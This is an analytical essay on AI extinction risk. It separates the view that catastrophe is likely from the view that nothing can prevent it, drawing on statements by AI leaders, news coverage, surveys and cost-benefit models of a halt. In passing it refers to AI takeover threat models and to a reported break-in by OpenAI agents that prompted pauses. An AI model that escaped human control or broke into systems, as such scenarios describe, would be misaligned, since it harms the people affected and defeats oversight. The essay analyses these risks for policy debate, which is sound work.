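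Musk is more resigned than MIRI, even though he puts the odds of doom much lower. In October 2026, MIRI's Soares was still calling for limits on advanced AI while warning that it could cause extinction within a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026). That same month, Musk said that in future even rich people would be unable to control AI and that it would control itself, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*.

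Musk is not consistent, though. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, Musk posted "Dario is right." He could hardly agree that companies must slow down if he were sure that nobody could. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that a few days later he answered a question about AI fears at a conference in Los Angeles by joking that we will all die anyway. Both remarks are weak evidence of what he believes. Grech noted that when President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, Musk did not defend it in the following days.

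### "We can't pause"

Other leaders are fatalistic only about whether superintelligence gets built. Sam Altman of OpenAI is sometimes counted among them because his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, so the metaphor sounds like lock-in. TechRadar reported that Altman had revealed AGI to be "now inevitable", but those words were TechRadar's. Fortune (2025) took the line to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, which is a claim about how far the technology has come.

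Altman's later behaviour supports the milder reading. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. He would have had no reason to promise that access if he thought humanity had passed the point of no return in 2025.

Amodei has argued much more explicitly that nobody can stop AI. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". In his view, the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so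 valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He thought people had probably made powerful AI inevitable when they invented the transistor, or perhaps when they learned to control fire.

Yet in the same essay Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", and wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. These views are compatible because he thinks people can still change the consequences of powerful AI, even though its arrival is fixed.

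The weakest step is about enforcement. Two months earlier, MIRI's researchers had published a draft treaty that proposed enforcing a halt mainly by tracking chips. Their mechanism might not work, but anyone arguing that no agreement is possible has to explain why it wouldn't. Amodei also relies on controlling chips. He wanted democracies to deny chips and chip-making machines to authoritarian states, which he thought could hold those states back for a few years and let the democracies build more carefully. In a footnote he wrote that export controls appear mostly to work. If so, governments can limit AI development by restricting computing power, and the remaining question is whether they would accept such limits themselves. China would have to admit inspectors and the United States would have to give up its lead, both of which are much harder than restricting exports.

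Amodei accuses pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof that AI will seek power. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to his own case for inevitability, which is also an argument about incentives. He describes how companies and governments would be tempted to behave and concludes that they could not behave otherwise. Believing that nobody will slow down can also be self-fulfilling, if believing in doom can.

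By September, Amodei had abandoned his forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the OpenAI agents' break-in had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

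The change was smaller than it looks. Amodei had allowed in January for a "slight moderation" in the pace, and in September he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He still rejected a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. The last two reasons bear on whether a pause is desirable, not on whether it is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop.

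Governments make the same kind of claim. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His claim depends entirely on his prediction of what China will choose to do. A Chinese minister could say the same about the United States, and both would be describing a situation they could end by talking to each other. Amodei mentioned in November that the White House had since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a pause, but it is more cooperation than Bessent's remark suggests.

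Companies can pause too, at least briefly. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after the break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Many of the people Axios quoted wanted governments or rivals to restrain the whole field, because they did not think their own company could safely slow down alone. There would be no point in asking for this if they thought the coordination problem had no solution.

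### What a 99.9% estimate leaves open

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, gives far higher odds than any of these leaders. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century at 99.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). The headline of a June interview, VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, gave the same figure, though his estimate has also appeared as 99.99%. Probably no one could tell a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so both figures are best read as "almost certainly".

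Even a probability this high doesn't establish that doom is locked in. Ana would say 99.9% if she thought that only a century-long halt would save humanity, that it would certainly work, and that it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Ben would give the same figure if he thought that no policy made any difference but saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that the whole theory of AI danger was wrong. To know which of them Yampolskiy resembles, we would need his estimate of the danger if people decided not to build superintelligence.

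People can also be partly fatalistic at moderate odds. Amodei describes, and rejects, the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. In a more careful version of this idea, the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can choose. Suppose there is a 45% chance that alignment is so easy that even careless companies will manage it, a 45% chance that it is too hard for anyone to manage in time, and a 10% chance that it is in between, so that it succeeds only with careful work. The probability of doom is then 55% if everyone is careless and 45% if everyone is careful.

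Someone with those estimates could fairly say that our fate is mostly out of our hands, but the ten percentage points that people do control are worth 800 million lives in expectation. The estimates also assume that nobody can get more time. The 45% covers cases where alignment is "so hard that nobody will manage it in time", and a long halt would move some of that probability into the range where careful work matters. Anyone who thinks nothing can change the outcome must therefore also think that politics can't produce such a halt.

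### Lock-in from two sources that reject it

MIRI argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Amodei and Bessent argue that nobody can stop the race to build powerful AI. A reader who believes both claims may well conclude that everyone will die and nobody can prevent it.

Neither MIRI nor Amodei believes the outcome can no longer be changed, but a careful reader could reach that conclusion by combining MIRI's view of the danger with the AI companies' view of the race. It seems sensible to trust MIRI about the danger, since it has studied the danger for decades and sells no AI, and to trust the companies about the race, since they are in it. However, MIRI rejects the companies' premise that the race can't be stopped, which is why it campaigns for a halt. Amodei rejects MIRI's premise, and writes that misalignment is neither inevitable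 nor even probable from first principles.

MIRI's premise applies to superintelligence built with today's methods and understanding, while Amodei's is only that somebody will build powerful AI by some method. Amodei wants a slower pace so that the methods can improve first. The argument for lock-in therefore needs a third premise, that nobody will improve the methods enough in time.

The two sides are also talking about different systems. By "powerful AI", Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, which can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. MIRI means superintelligence. Superintelligence may follow quickly from powerful AI, especially if AI does the research, but governments that fail to prevent powerful AI might still manage to stop before superintelligence. Scott Alexander hopes careful companies will do roughly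 that if there is no pause.

If a reader gives each of the three premises an 80% chance of being true, and the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The two premises probably aren't independent. Amodei thinks that nobody can stop the race because AI is "such a glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year and offering a great military advantage. But if MIRI is right, superintelligence would kill whoever built it, so a government that understood this would have nothing to gain from winning the race. If MIRI's premise is true and people find out in time, there is much less reason to believe the companies' premise. If that cut the chance that nobody can stop the race from 80% to 40%, the chance of lock-in would fall to about 26%.

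Whether people would find out in time is uncertain, and the most convincing evidence that superintelligence kills everyone would come too late to act on. The OpenAI break-in helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, which suggests that warnings can work on people who are racing. But it did not persuade Bessent, who said weeks later that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

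Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, comes close to accepting both halves of the argument. Axios reported that he saw OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to build systems that would be difficult, if not impossible, to control. But he described them as "gambling with our lives", which implies that the outcome is still uncertain. His resignation and public warning also suggest he thought people could still change it.

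Musk accepts even more of the argument that doom is locked in. He has said that nobody can stop AI and that humans will lose control of it, and he rejects the conclusion only because he expects uncontrolled AI to bring abundance. Anyone who agreed with Musk about the race and with Yudkowsky about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do would have to think that doom is locked in.

The table lists these positions and that of Geoffrey Hinton, who also thinks AI development will not stop. The odds refer to different outcomes and periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

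| Speaker | Stated odds of catastrophe | What they treat as settled | What they think people can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% for extinction within a century | Unclear from the figure alone | Unclear from the figure alone |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% for being killed by AI | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Whether anyone builds it |
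| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% for extinction without an aggressive policy response | The same | The same |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Somebody will build powerful AI | How fast, how carefully and which countries lead |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% in the past, "not zero" in July 2026 | Somebody will build superintelligence, and humans will probably lose control of it | What values it has, and how companies check each other's models |
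| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, not meant as a prediction | AI development will continue | Whether companies must prove models safe, and whether states cooperate in time |
| Sam Altman | None given here | The takeoff has started | How fast it goes, and who inspects the companies |
| Scott Bessent | None given here | The United States can't pause, because China won't | Which country leads |

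## How often does public debate treat the two positions as one?

Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Researchers have studied how newspapers cover AI, and pollsters have asked people how much they worry about it, but their questions don't separate a catastrophe that is likely from one that nobody can prevent.

### What researchers have measured

Many researchers who study news coverage of AI ask whether journalists are too excited about it. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed three leading US dailies and found a cautious tone, with more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 earlier studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". If that still holds, articles about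 extinction are a small part of AI news, and a general study of AI coverage will reveal little about them.

Other studies examine which dangers get attention. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares six countries and finds that left- and right-leaning American outlets prioritise different risks and describe them in politicised language. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* finds that three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Horvathova's thesis at the London School of Economics looks specifically at AI as an existential risk in British news. Its subject is the right one, but it closely reads selected articles to show whose views dominate the debate and doesn't measure frequency.

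The national poll closest to this question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter. Of those surveyed, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23% expected governments or technical obstacles to prevent it. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. These two majorities must overlap, so at least roughly 30% of respondents both expected superhuman AI and wanted to pause work on it.

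Those people are a bit like Ana, who expects governments to fail but still wants them to try. But the pollsters asked what will happen, not what people could still do about it. Someone who expected superhuman AI may have thought it unstoppable, or may just have doubted that anyone would stop it. Bryson Gillette's own summary treats these two views as one when it describes "the perceived inevitability of development".

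Live Science did something similar with a poll of its readers in September 2025. Of the 1,787 respondents, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 5% thought AI would never get that far, so at most about 10% can have chosen any other answer. Yet in the headline of *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, Live Science said that readers believed it was too late to stop AI. That view came from the comments, where one reader wrote, "It is too late, thank God I am old". Some of those who voted to stop may have thought it was impossible, but the poll doesn't show how many.

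*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports that about 35% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that we can always turn off AIs if they behave badly. That figure doesn't measure how many believe doom is locked in, because an expert who disagrees with the statement may think, as MIRI does, that people can decline to build AIs they couldn't turn off.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the most carefully worded question to people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, like the 97% that Ana gives for a world without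 a halt. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. Their survey shows that an audience can rate the danger very high and still want something done about it, though it doesn't show what the audience thought would work.

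### Ten articles and a rule

Without a count, the next best option is to examine individual articles. The ten below cover three episodes in which journalists had to explain very high or very alarming odds to a general audience.

In August 2025, The Atlantic reported that Soares wasn't saving for retirement, and Tangermann retold the story for the technology site Futurism. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the following month. WIRED interviewed them both, and NPR broadcast a report, published online as Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Vox reviewed the book in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, and Lawfare reviewed it in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

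The third episode began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at over 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days. The four articles on this episode are Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) in Fortune, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) for Scripps News.

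The rule for sorting them is simple:

- **Odds only:** the piece reports that catastrophe is likely or possible and mentions nothing anyone could do about it.
- **Odds and remedy:** it also mentions some action that might lower the danger, whoever proposes it.
- **Nothing can be done:** it states or implies that the outcome is settled, or that the people it describes think so.

For Tom's Hardware and Scripps, the classification rests on the headline and opening, which are all that many people see.

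| Article | Classification | Wording behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | Nothing can be done | "All that’s left to do is raise the alarm" |
| Tangermann, Futurism | Nothing can be done | AI has "already guaranteed the final nail in humanity’s coffin" |
| WIRED | Odds and remedy | Steps exist that could prevent extinction, but even the authors don't expect the world to take them |
| Kaste, NPR | Odds and remedy | "it's time to hit the brakes" |
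| Vox | Odds and remedy | "the only reasonable thing to do is stop all efforts to build it" |
| Kraus, Lawfare | Odds and remedy | "suspending all efforts to make machines think" |
| Axios | Odds and remedy | AI companies "practically beg for regulation or a global pause" |
| Forlini, Fortune | Odds and remedy | "people should call their legislators" |
| Tom's Hardware | Odds only | "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" |
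| Brown, Scripps | Odds only | AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade" |

Of the ten articles, six mention a remedy, two give only the odds, and two imply that nothing can be done. The articles were chosen for their relevance, so they serve as an illustration and provide almost no evidence about the press as a whole. Even if they were a random sample, two out of ten would be compatible with a true share of articles implying that nothing can be done from about 3% to 56%.

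Two of the six pieces classed as "odds and remedy" could go elsewhere. WIRED mentions a remedy only to dismiss its chances, and says the book's "would" should be "will", so a stricter reader might move it to the last group. Forlini complains that Coxon gave people a terrifying forecast and no idea what to do about it. Her article is classed as "odds and remedy" because she reports that other people were telling the public to call their legislators. Moving both pieces would make the tally four, three and three.

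Forlini is right that Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project that anyone could shut down. But she also quotes him asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". He was arguing against fatalism, at least among people who build AI, but he didn't tell the rest of his audience what he wanted from them.

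The Atlantic's article is the hardest to classify. Its author, Matteo Wong, wrote that the doomers were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism", which is a hedged description of a mood. As evidence he quoted Soares's remark about running out of time, which was only about technological safeguards. Wong also reported that Soares was now more focused on "awareness raising" than on research, and was about to publish a book. Someone who thinks nothing can be done has little reason to raise awareness. But Wong gave only the book's title, not its call for a halt, and without that the alarm seems to have no purpose.

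### How the remedy gets lost

Hendrycks, the other researcher who wasn't saving for retirement, had told The Atlantic what he expected the economy to look like if people were still around. Tangermann turned that condition into a prediction, writing that Hendrycks is "expecting humanity to no longer be around by his retirement". He also turned Wong's "sort of fatalism" into certainty. Tangermann later said that experts think humanity isn't preparing sufficiently, which would make little sense if nobody could change the outcome, but he had already told readers what the researchers believe in his headline and first sentence.

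The same thing happened to Hubinger, but faster. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two days later, a small AI news site ran *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), which quoted him as saying that the company has "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", without the "yet". The headline also attributes Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years to Coxon and moves the deadline to 2030. Each change makes doom look a little closer to settled, though none amounts to a claim that it is locked in.

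Short formats leave even less room, and a writer who begins with the danger and cuts from the end will usually cut the remedy first. The text with a video report, Fox LA's *AI could wipe out humanity in a decade, researcher warns*, is a single paragraph that covers only the 10%, Coxon's accusation and the missing plan. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) promised to tell readers "just how much time we have left", as if the date were already fixed.

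It takes only a few words to keep the two positions separate. The summary of Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) notes that the debate had heated up since several executives endorsed slowing AI development. Even a reader who stops there knows that people in the industry think they could do something about the risk.

Even careful writers can obscure what a probability is conditional on. Vox's reviewer reported that Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would "pretty much definitely" kill us all, then gave figures of 99.5% for Yudkowsky and "above 95 percent" for Soares. Yudkowsky had given his figure as the chance that AI would kill a particular reporter, which takes into account the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in time. The review puts that figure beside a claim about what would happen if somebody did build one. The two probabilities can differ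 a lot. Someone who sees a 95% danger if superintelligence is built, and a 25% chance that nobody builds it, would put the overall danger at about 71%.

The review then made Soares sound more certain of doom than he was. He had objected to the word "risk", and the reviewer explained that this was "how sure he is that we’re going to die". Soares himself explained that people in a car careening towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk" but shout at the driver to stop. He was sure the car would go over if it kept going, but shouting would be pointless if the brakes didn't work. The reviewer quoted all of this accurately and reported the demand to stop building AI in the next paragraph, so a reader could see both positions without noticing that they differ.

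Soares has made the same slip. The abstract of the Harvard survey first describes the risk "resulting from unimpeded AI development". In the next sentence, Kestin and Soares give the median answer of 70% as the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, without stating that condition. A journalist who quoted only the second sentence would quote it accurately but report a conditional estimate as an overall forecast.

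The term p(doom) adds to the confusion because people use it for both the probability and the event. In an explainer during the September panic, Axios asks, "What are the odds of p(doom)?" and later, "Can p(doom) be prevented?" The second question is the right one to ask about the catastrophe, and Axios answers it with kill switches and controls on biological weapons. But when p(doom) means the catastrophe, it is difficult to explain that a high probability of doom may already include a forecast that people won't prevent it.

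People can also confuse the two positions when they overlook dates. AI 2027, a scenario written by a group of researchers in 2025, describes AI becoming all-powerful within a few years and eventually killing nearly everyone. According to Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years*, it suggests that by 2030 AI could be so far ahead of humans that "resistance or regulation would be futile". Lock-in after a certain point would be a reason to regulate before 2030, but someone skimming the article might remember the word "futile" and forget the date.

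MIRI is partly to blame for the confusion. Kraus's review opens by accurately quoting Yudkowsky's 2022 line that "survival is unattainable", several paragraphs before mentioning that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at least states a condition in its title, but Kraus also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Anyone who combines that forecast with the title will conclude that superintelligence will eventually kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that conclusion only because they think a halt could delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which is a lot to expect readers to infer from the title.

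### What opponents mean by "doomer"

The word "doomer" also carries associations from climate debates, where, as AISafety.info noted, belief in inevitable catastrophe is more common. Andrew Doyle, writing after Coxon's resignation, warned that people would find it easy to dismiss AI researchers as "doom-mongering", like Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle thought the comparison was unfair because many of the people warning about AI have formidable credentials. Most of them also say, unlike McPherson, that people can still prevent the disaster.

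Despite this association, the AI industry and its political allies mostly accuse doomers of something other than despair. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in the spring of 2023, defined an "AI doomer" as someone who makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, says that AI should be stopped, and believes that only he and a few "chosen ones" can stop it, so "scared/hopeless people" should support him. In this account, the hopeless people are the doomer's audience, while he claims to have a remedy and wants money for it.

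Techdirt quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, making much the same point when he compared AI doomism to "an apocalyptic religion". Weiss-Blatt also included a comment from Adam Thierer, who complained that doomers prefer vague, top-down precautions and rarely discuss how these would work or what they would cost. These critics think doomers want to do far too much, a complaint that, fair or not, doesn't apply to people who think nothing will help.

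In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, stretched the label further by using "doomer cult" for people who wanted AI regulation and feared widespread job losses, The Atlantic reported. This merges a different pair of groups, those who expect extinction and those who want rules for ordinary reasons. The label is politically useful because people worried about unemployment may not want to be associated with a cult.

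The people given that label didn't behave like fatalists either. They still cared about policy, which they would have no reason to do if they thought it made no difference. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, they still generally favoured stronger regulation after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, and worried that the disappointment would endanger recent progress, such as California's AI safety law and the EU's AI Act. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse" and called posts by Sacks and a White House colleague "deranged and/or dishonest".

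### When the charge of fatalism fits

Some statements do clearly assert that doom is locked in. The Live Science commenter who was glad to be old had concluded that nobody could stop AI and that the results would be a catastrophe. That comment came from an ordinary reader, as did the remark about the genie that Live Science put in its headline. The reporter described the comments fairly but mistakenly presented them as the view of readers who had mostly voted to stop or delay AI.

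Taken literally, Yudkowsky's 2022 summary is also fatalistic, and so is Musk's "Yes, pretty much" when asked whether it was all inevitable. A journalist who quotes either as fatalism is wrong only if they treat Yudkowsky's line as his whole position or assume Musk meant that extinction was inevitable.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary people confuse the two positions less often than the headlines might suggest. Axios reported in September 2026 that people outside the AI laboratories increasingly heard the warnings "as a safety alarm". It compared Hubinger's post to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers who heard that would want Boeing to stop building the planes and would be unlikely to conclude that crashes were inevitable. Forlini's friend, an arts reporter, similarly asked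 about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". But a story that gives only the odds probably prompts that question more easily when the risk is 10% than when it is 99.5%, and neither Axios nor Forlini measured how people reacted.

### How to count it properly

A proper study would start with a database of news and draw a random sample from every article that mentions human extinction, or p(doom), in connection with AI. The number needed depends on the precision wanted. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

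n = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

articles. If about 20% of articles imply that nothing can be done, pinning that down to within four percentage points would take about 384 of them. The sample should cover at least a couple of years, since a single week like the one after Coxon's resignation could otherwise dominate it.

Two people would then read each article without knowing the other's answers and record any odds, any conditions attached to them, any remedy, and any suggestion that the outcome is fixed. They should score the headline separately from the text, because the headline on Kaste's article calls the apocalypse "nigh" but the text discusses brakes. The borderline cases of WIRED and Forlini suggest that the two readers would sometimes disagree, so the researchers would have to publish how often they did.

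Reading the articles would not be enough to identify mistakes, because some people do believe doom is locked in. Researchers would have to compare each article with its subject's full statements and count it as merging the two positions only if the writer attributes that belief to someone who rejects it. They should then divide that count by the number of articles about people who think doom is likely but not locked in. Including articles about moderates, whom few journalists would mistake for fatalists, would make the rate look lower.

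An accurate article can also leave its readers with the wrong idea. To test this, researchers could randomly give people one of several versions of the same story, one with only the odds, one with the proposed remedy in the last paragraph, and one with the remedy in the headline. Readers would then be asked how likely the person in the story thinks the catastrophe is, and whether she thinks anyone could still prevent it. If those who saw a higher figure were more likely to answer "no" to the second question, even when nothing in the story justified it, the number itself would be causing some of the misunderstanding. Pollsters could also ask members of the public whether they expect governments to stop superintelligence, and then whether they think governments could if they tried.

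## What does each position commit a person to?

Forecasting a 95% chance of doom doesn't by itself settle what anyone should do. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he helped found OpenAI, which set out to build it. Yudkowsky was at least as alarmed, and he eventually campaigned for a ban.

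A forecaster has to keep the numbers consistent. Suppose Dana puts doom at 95% and gives a halt a 30% chance. Even if doom were certain without a halt, it would have to be about 83% likely with one, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.83 is about 0.95. So Dana can't also say that a halt would probably save everyone unless she lowers her 95% estimate or gives a halt a much smaller chance.

### When a halt is worth its costs

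A halt makes sense if it lowers the risk by enough to justify its costs, such as lost medicines, slower growth and intrusive inspections. One way to compare the two is to ask how large an increase in the chance of doom a person would accept to avoid those costs. That person should favour a halt if

P(doom given no halt) − P(doom given halt) > acceptable extra risk

where the left side counts only the difference that the halt itself makes.

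Suppose two people would each accept up to three extra percentage points of risk to avoid a halt in AI development. One thinks a halt would cut the chance of doom from 10% to 2%, and should favour it. The other is more pessimistic but should oppose the halt, because they think it would cut the chance only from 95% to 94%. They might expect governments to abandon it before anyone solved alignment.

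How much a person loses by waiting also depends on the forecast, since a pessimist expects fewer benefits from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, allows for this by counting years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well and cured ageing, they might have about 1,400, based on keeping the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

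If the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, building it lengthens lives on average whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. At a 95% risk, people could expect 70 years instead of 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off falls to 33%.

Most people who want a halt want it to end eventually, so they are proposing something between "now" and "never". The table extends Bostrom's calculation to a delay and gives the average years of life that people alive today could expect. It uses invented risks and assumes that about one person in 40 dies each year during the delay.

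| What waiting does to the risk | Build now | Wait two years | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it from 10% to 2% | 1,260 | 1,307 | 1,077 |
| Cuts it from 95% to 50% | 70 | 668 | 554 |
| Leaves it at 95% | 70 | 69 | 63 |

By this measure, someone who puts the risk of doom at 10% should want a two-year halt but not a ten-year one, because too many people would die of other causes during the longer wait. Someone at 95% should want either halt if it cuts the risk to 50%, and neither if it doesn't lower the risk at all. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours building sooner because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting lowers the risk little.

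Bostrom acknowledges that these calculations leave out everyone not yet born. If future generations count, a ten-year delay is a small loss compared with extinction, and the person who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably want a much longer halt. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He and Bostrom could disagree about what to do even if they accepted the same probabilities.

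How much risk is acceptable also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider an AI that can do all human work and that would either make the economy grow by 30% a year or kill everyone immediately. They estimate the highest risk of extinction that a planner acting for all humanity should accept to build it. The limit is about 0.28% if extra wealth adds less and less well-being, up to a ceiling, and about 45% if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

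So two planners who both put the risk at 10% could disagree about whether to build AI. Growiec and Prettner favour the first assumption because it fits most estimates of how people treat risk. If the planner values wealth even more than in the second case, building AI is optimal in their model at any risk short of certainty because the benefits become infinite, which is a good reason not to rely on that version of the model.

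How much a halt or slowdown lowers the risk depends partly on what researchers achieve in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control over AI if it works at full speed. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes its normal schedule, the chance falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

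That result holds only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, the regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI by more than a year. To stay under the cap, researchers must halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17 months even if they use all the laboratory's computing power. Development can last 30 months at most, so the regulator cannot meet both goals if research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is. Two people who both start at 75% can therefore disagree about pacing if one trusts safety research more.

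A badly designed halt could also raise the risk. Bostrom points out that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or exempt the military and push AI work into secret programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead once it ended. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as training to prevent that leap. Anyone applying the rule should include these dangers in the probability of doom given a halt. If the halt is bad enough, that probability could be higher than the probability without one.

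### Does near-certainty license anything?

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026), the suspect had a manifesto warning that AI would cause humanity's extinction, and some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attack.

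Critics accuse people who expect extinction of being inconsistent if they don't resort to violence. *You can't trust violence*, an essay written in response to the attack, recounts the claim that anyone who really believed AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. Critics also say that talk of extinction drives other people to violence, whatever the speaker intends.

The first accusation confuses the size of the danger with the effect of an attack. The danger could count in favour of an attack only if the attack lowered the probability of doom, and a 95% forecast gives no reason to think it would. The essay's answer is that violence is not a realistic way to stop AI, and that terrorism would help critics discredit the people warning about it. That seems right, because many companies in several countries are building AI, and an attack on one would leave the others still building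 it. A treaty, meanwhile, needs the support of governments, which have good reason to shun terrorists.

Even a 10% chance of extinction means about 800 million expected deaths. If expected deaths on that scale justified violence, they would justify it for many people with moderate estimates too, including some who run AI companies. Someone who thinks doom is locked in, by contrast, can't justify an attack as a way to prevent it, because they believe nothing can.

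Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in "Death With Dignity", where an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world. It will almost certainly fail, but the questioner argues that everyone should act as if it will work, since otherwise we are all dead anyway. Yudkowsky replies that schemes like this are usually harmful, because the people who come up with them dismiss every objection with the same argument. The schemes also take money and effort from people who are facing the situation as it is and might be able to use unexpected good luck.

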